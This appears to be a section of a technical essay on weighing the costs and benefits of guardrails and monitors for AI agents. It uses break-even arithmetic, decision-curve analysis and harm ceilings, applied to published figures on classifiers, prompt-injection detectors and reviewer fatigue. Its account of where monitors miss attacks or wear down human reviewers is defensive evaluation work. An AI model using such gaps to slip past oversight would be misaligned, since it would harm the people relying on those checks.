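Over a fixed number of runs, let $h$ be the number of harms the guardrail prevents and $g$ the number of new harms it causes, for instance when a blocked agent takes a damaging detour. Let $f$ be the number of induced failures. If a harm costs $H$ on average, a finished task is worth $V$, delay costs $D$ and running the guardrail costs $R$, then

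$$\text{net effect}=hH-gH-fV-D-R$$

Running costs include the time of anyone who answers approval requests. All three counts are differences between guarded and unguarded runs, not the number of actions blocked. Comparing the two arms gives only $h-g$, not $h$ and $g$ separately, but that is enough if new harms do about as much damage as the ones prevented.

### A break-even example

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 runs would end in serious harm without a guardrail. The guardrail prevents 83% of these harms, or 16.6. (That is the share implied by the 17% miss rate that Anthropic published for auto mode, if every correct block prevents a harm.) It also causes two new harms and makes the agent fail 200 tasks worth $100 each. Delay and running costs come to $5,000, or 50 cents a run. The net effect in dollars is

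$$(16.6-2)H-200\times100-5{,}000=14.6H-25{,}000$$

The guardrail therefore breaks even when the average harm costs about $1,712. It loses $17,700 if the average is $500 and gains $121,000 if the average is $10,000.

The average harm can cost far more than the typical one. If nine harms in ten cost $200 and the tenth costs $50,000, the average is $5,180, and the guardrail is worth having even though most of the harms it prevents cost only $200.

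This table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Original value | Changed to | Break-even cost of a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and running costs | $5,000 | $2,500 or $10,000 | $1,541 or $2,055 |
| New harms caused | 2 | 0 or 4 | $1,506 or $1,984 |
| Share of harms prevented | 83% | 91% or 70% | $1,543 or $2,083 |
| Value of a task | $100 | $50 or $200 | $1,027 or $3,082 |
| Tasks lost | 200 | 60 or 340 | $753 or $2,671 |
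| Harmful runs without the guardrail | 20 | 200 or 2 | $152 or none |

Whether the guardrail helps overall depends on how many runs would be harmful without it. If only two would be, the guardrail prevents 1.66 harms and causes two, so it does more harm than good no matter how serious each harm is.

A tenfold change in the number of lost tasks would matter about as much, but a team can measure lost tasks fairly well. The range of 60 to 340 lost tasks is roughly the 95% interval from an experiment with 1,960 pairs of runs, if the two runs have different outcomes in one pair out of ten. The harm rate is much harder to estimate, because few teams have watched an unguarded agent do thousands of real tasks. An estimate based on deliberately risky tests could easily be ten times too high.

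### How small error rates add up

Auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. If those errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken block would be 33.0% in a run of 100 harmless calls and 86.5% in a run of 500.

The number of tasks lost to mistaken blocks depends on how often the agent recovers from them, so a team needs to know the recovery rate at least as much as the rate of mistaken blocks. At that error rate, 10,000 runs of 100 calls contain about 4,000 mistaken blocks. If the agent recovers from 19 blocks in 20, the guardrail loses 200 tasks, as in the example, and the break-even cost of a harm is $1,712. If every block ended its run, the guardrail would lose about 3,300 tasks, and the break-even cost would rise to about $23,000. Anthropic reports that a mistaken block in auto mode causes a single retry and that the agent usually finds another way, but it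 gives no recovery rate.

Real errors also cluster. If mistaken blocks came in groups of four, the same 4,000 blocks would affect about 950 runs instead of 3,300. But each affected run would be harder to recover, because the agent would keep running into the same error.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides evidence that these errors cluster. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks, which produced 339 harmless tool outputs, and ran detectors for planted instructions on those outputs. Three of the detectors flagged nearly the same share of outputs but affected very different numbers of tasks. The last column shows roughly what would happen if errors were independent, at an average of 3.5 outputs per task.

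| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one flag | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged the most outputs but affected the fewest tasks. The last column is slightly too high because tasks vary in length, but that can't explain the differences between detectors, because they all ran on the same tasks. Liu counts every affected task as lost, assuming that the deployment drops the flagged output or stops the task. That assumption is too pessimistic for a guardrail that lets the agent try again.

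Clustering also explains how a session can reach auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row. If mistaken blocks were independent, only about one call in 16 million would start such a series. When a session reaches the limit, the guardrail is probably repeating one mistake, or the agent is pursuing something forbidden.

### Adjusting for how common risk is

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of risky tasks than real work does. If a share $\pi$ of real tasks is risky, and the guardrail's average effect is $\Delta_r$ on risky tasks and $\Delta_s$ on harmless ones, its effect in real use is

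$$\Delta=\pi\Delta_r+(1-\pi)\Delta_s$$

When Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard with GPT-5.6-Terra, the guardrail lowered attack success by 22.3 points and the score on harmless tasks by 1.6 points. The table shows what those two effects would amount to over 10,000 runs, assuming the score is a completion rate and each task is worth $100.

| Share of runs under attack | Attacks prevented | Tasks lost | Break-even cost of an attack |
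|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,115 | 80 | $7 |
| 1% | 22 | 158 | $710 |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 160 | $7,168 |

The 1.6-point loss could be due to chance, but if it is real, the break-even cost is about a thousand times higher in the last row than in the first. Almost any guardrail looks worthwhile on a test set full of attacks, because it has many opportunities to help and few to cause failures.

Weighing safety gains against failures can even favour a guardrail that stops nearly everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard that either lets a coding agent's action run or refers it to a person. The penalty was 1 for referring a safe action and 50 for letting through an action that should never run. On 125 actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty referred almost all of them. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio between the penalties would change this result.

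The mix of actions matters just as much. Turan chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or had to be blocked. If only one action in 1,000 should never run and the rest are safe, the average penalty per action is 1 unit for referring everything and 0.05 for letting everything through.

The denominator is easy to get wrong when weighing mistaken blocks against missed violations. *SARC* (2026) gives an example in which a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a mistaken block. Raising the rate of mistaken blocks from 1% to 5% is then worthwhile if it lowers the rate of missed violations by more than 0.04 percentage points. This is correct only if the rate of missed violations is a share of all actions. Researchers usually report it as a share of harmful actions, and if one action in 1,000 is harmful, that share has to fall by more than 40 percentage points.

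When harm is rare, most alerts are also wrong, as with auto mode's blocks. In *StepShield* (2026), about 60% of the best monitor's alerts are correct on a test set where 8.1% of cases are rogue. If one case in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study includes a larger share of sick people than the general population does. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, keep the test's measured error rates but replace the study's share of sick people with the true share. If the true share is unknown, they repeat the calculation over a plausible range. A team can do the same with the share of risky tasks.

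Reweighting assumes that the risky and harmless tasks in the test resemble real ones. Medical studies that recruit patients and healthy people separately often violate this assumption. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, the patients tend to be unusually sick and the others unusually healthy, so the diagnostic test looks more accurate than it is. Planted attacks may likewise be more blatant than an agent's ordinary mistakes, and harmless test tasks may be less ambiguous than real requests. A team can reduce this bias by measuring the guardrail's effect separately on blatant attacks, subtle overreach, routine work and harmless work that looks risky, then giving each its own weight.

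Liu's results suggest that the estimate of harm prevented will be less reliable than the estimate of lost work. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench, but their ability to catch attacks transferred poorly between benchmarks. With each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs, Prismor caught 72.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench. PIGuard caught 95.1% on a benchmark whose inputs resembled its training data and 2.1% on AgentDojo.

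### Decision-curve analysis

Doctors also have to weigh false alarms against missed cases, and since 2006 they have had a simple method for this, decision-curve analysis. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) illustrates it with an invented study of 100 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. Performing a biopsy on every man finds all 25 aggressive cancers, but 75 of the biopsies are unnecessary. Using a new marker to choose whom to biopsy would find 22 cancers with 72 biopsies, 50 of them unnecessary. The marker would therefore avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies but miss three cancers.

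To compare the two policies, the researchers ask a doctor how many biopsies would be acceptable to find one aggressive cancer. An answer of ten means that the doctor would biopsy anyone with at least a 10% risk, and that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With $p_t$ for this threshold risk and $N$ for the number of patients, the net benefit is

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{N}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

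At a 10% threshold, the net benefit is 16.7% for biopsying every man and 16.4% for using the marker, so the marker is slightly worse. At 20%, the figures are 6.3% and 9.5%, so the marker is better. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each policy, including treating everyone and treating no one, over a range of thresholds. People who disagree about the right threshold can then see whether their disagreement affects the choice of policy.

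A harmful call corresponds to a cancer, and blocking a call corresponds to doing a biopsy. In Rousson and Zumbrunn's notation, the guardrail should block a call when its probability of harm is at least $p_t=L/(L+P)$, where $L$ would be the cost of a mistaken block and $P$ the value of a correct one. Suppose a correct block saves $10,000. If a mistaken block ends a $100 task, the threshold is about 1%. If the agent recovers from 19 of every 20 mistaken blocks, a mistaken block costs about $5 on average, and the threshold falls to about one in 2,000. A stricter guardrail is therefore justified when agents can recover from mistaken blocks more easily.

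The method can also compare two versions of a guardrail. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then in every 10,000 calls, auto mode's fast filter alone would stop about one more dangerous call than both stages together, but it would also mistakenly block about 809 more safe ones. The filter alone is the better choice only if missing a dangerous call is more than about 780 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Anthropic tested only 52 real dangerous actions, so that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 350 to 2,000.

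Results from two arms are a better basis for the calculation than counts of blocks. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* calculates net benefit as the fall in the rate of bad events minus the product of the treatment rate and the harm of treatment relative to the harm of an event. A team can replace treatments with lost tasks. In the break-even example, if a harm costs $10,000, the 200 lost tasks equal two harms and the $5,000 of overhead equals half a harm. The net benefit is $14.6-2-0.5=12.1$ harms per 10,000 runs, the same as that of a free guardrail that prevented 12.1 harms and had no side effects.

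This method makes little use of statistical significance. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, argue that people should usually choose the option with the highest expected value, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. For example, someone hurrying home should take the bus route that averages 30 minutes rather than the one that averages 35.

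The bus reasoning seems to conflict with a non-inferiority test, which rejects a guardrail until the data rule out an unacceptable loss. That reasoning suits a team that has to choose now and can easily switch later. A non-inferiority test is better when a mistake would be hard to undo, or when the people who built the guardrail are also testing it. With either approach, a wide interval is a reason to run more tests if a wrong choice would have serious consequences.

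### Three rules that choose differently

Once a team has its estimates, it can choose the option with the lowest expected loss. It can instead set a limit on severe harm and choose the option with the lowest expected loss within that limit. Or it can keep every option that no other option beats on all measures, a set called the Pareto frontier, and leave the final choice to people.

The robot guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested show how much the rule matters. The last two columns below, calculated from their hazard and completion rates, show how many lost tasks one hazard must count as for each guardrail to have the lowest expected loss, ignoring delay.

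| Guardrail | Hazards on unsafe instructions | Safe tasks completed | Cheapest if half of instructions are unsafe | Cheapest if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 64.8% | Under 0.08 tasks | Under 8 tasks |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 63.8% | 0.08 to 0.75 | 8 to 74 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 21.2% | 53.0% | 0.75 to 2.7 | 74 to 268 |
| EMBGuard | 19.6% | 45.8% | Never | Never |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 11.3% | Over 2.7 | Over 268 |

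If a hazard is as bad as 50 lost tasks and 1% of instructions are unsafe, AgentSpec has the lowest expected loss. With the same weighting, RoboSafe would have the lowest expected loss on the test set, where half the instructions are unsafe, despite its 11.3% completion rate.

A team that accepts hazards on at most 20% of unsafe instructions would choose EMBGuard, because agents complete far more safe tasks with it than with RoboSafe, the only other guardrail below that limit. But EMBGuard never has the lowest expected cost. Chance could explain the difference between its hazard rate and Llama Guard's, and its estimated rate of 19.6% is too close to 20% to show that the true rate is below the limit.

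All five options are on the frontier, including no guardrail at all, because each step down the table trades completed tasks for fewer hazards.

### When expected cost is enough

Expected cost uses every measurement and treats a large harm and many small ones consistently. A team can also apply it to individual steps. In *CASEL* (2026), a system for deciding when to check an agent's actions, a check is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its weighted cost. The agent is therefore checked most where a mistake is likely and would do serious harm, and little elsewhere.

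This works well when harms are common enough to count, money or effort can repair them, and the organisation that gains from the agent also bears the losses from its mistakes. For example, if an unwanted edit to a file under version control takes ten minutes to undo, there is little reason to prevent every such edit no matter how many failures the guardrail causes.

Estimates of expected cost are less reliable when harms are rare. Suppose one run in 100,000 causes $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $500 per run, but a test of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such case. The team would then probably estimate the loss at zero.

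An average is a good guide when gains in some runs can offset losses in others, but irreversible harm can make that impossible. A company that goes bankrupt after one leak has no later runs in which to recover or to correct the guardrail using what it learned.

It is easy to understate the cost of an incident that harms third parties. Suppose a leak costs a customer $2,000, but the company expects to pay only $100 in compensation. If the company counts only its own loss, the guardrail in the break-even example looks like a waste of money, though it is worth having once the customer's loss is included. Even when the calculation uses the full $2,000, the customer still bears a risk, perhaps without having agreed to it, while someone else gets the productivity gains.

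### Ceilings on severe harm

With a ceiling, a company doesn't have to put a price on a catastrophe, and customers or regulators can check whether the company meets it. Hong and colleagues argue that, where a single incident could cause severe damage, what matters is whether certain actions can be ruled out, not how the agent usually behaves. They found that simple program checks and other fixed rules could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks. A ceiling of zero is realistic for requirements that can be enforced this way, as long as the written rule covers the whole danger.

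For harms that only a fallible model can recognise, the ceiling has to be above zero. *CORA* (2026), which guards agents that operate phone apps, lets the user set a limit $\alpha$ on the expected rate of harmful actions. It scores each proposed action for risk and allows those below a threshold. To set that threshold, it uses $n$ labelled examples and takes the highest value for which

$$\frac{\text{harmful examples allowed}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

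The limit holds on average if real actions resemble the examples. Strict limits need a lot of data. A limit of 0.01% requires 9,999 examples, even if the guardrail allows none of the harmful ones.

A team also has to decide what the limit is a percentage of. *CORA* measures harmful actions that run as a share of all proposed actions. If the guardrail allows only half of the proposals, a 1% limit permits up to 2% of the actions that run to be harmful. One version of *CASEL* instead limits the share of harmful actions among those that run without a check. With its error bound, a team needs about 15,000 examples to show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, even if none of the examples are harmful.

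A limit on harm per run is safer than a limit per action. *G-CARB* (2026) shows that harmless actions can dilute a per-action rate. One disastrous action in a run of ten gives a rate of 10%, but adding 990 harmless actions lowers it to 0.1% without undoing any damage. If 1% of actions were harmful and the errors were independent, 63% of runs with 100 actions would contain at least one harmful action.

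The exact level of a ceiling is somewhat arbitrary, and the rule rejects an option just above it even if the only alternative below it loses most of the agent's work. In Turan's test, catching every dangerous action meant referring nearly every safe one to a person.

Even that may not meet the ceiling, because reviewers tire. Turan simulated a reviewer whose reliability starts to fall after 25 requests. When the guard referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, but a team still shouldn't count each referral to a person as a harm prevented.

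### When to leave the choice open

A frontier is useful when the people affected disagree about how bad a harm is. It rules out options that nobody should choose and shows the trade-offs among the rest. It doesn't determine which of the remaining options is best, and it rules out fewer options as the number of measures grows, because almost every option is then best at something.

The frontier also depends on which tasks are included. Davidovich and colleagues compared success and cost under their strictest policy, and Grok 4.5 was on the frontier when all 89 tasks were included. When only the 82 possible tasks were included, it was no longer on the frontier because it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on success and cost more. With small samples, an option can be on or off the frontier by chance, so a team should keep options that are close to the frontier until it has more data.

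A team can also combine the three rules. It can first exclude every option that breaks a ceiling on irreversible harm or harm to third parties, using the upper end of the interval for the harm rate. It can then show the options left on the frontier to the people who will bear the risks and lose work to the guardrails. If they can agree on a range for the cost of the remaining harms, expected cost will often settle the choice, because one option may have the lowest expected cost across the whole range.
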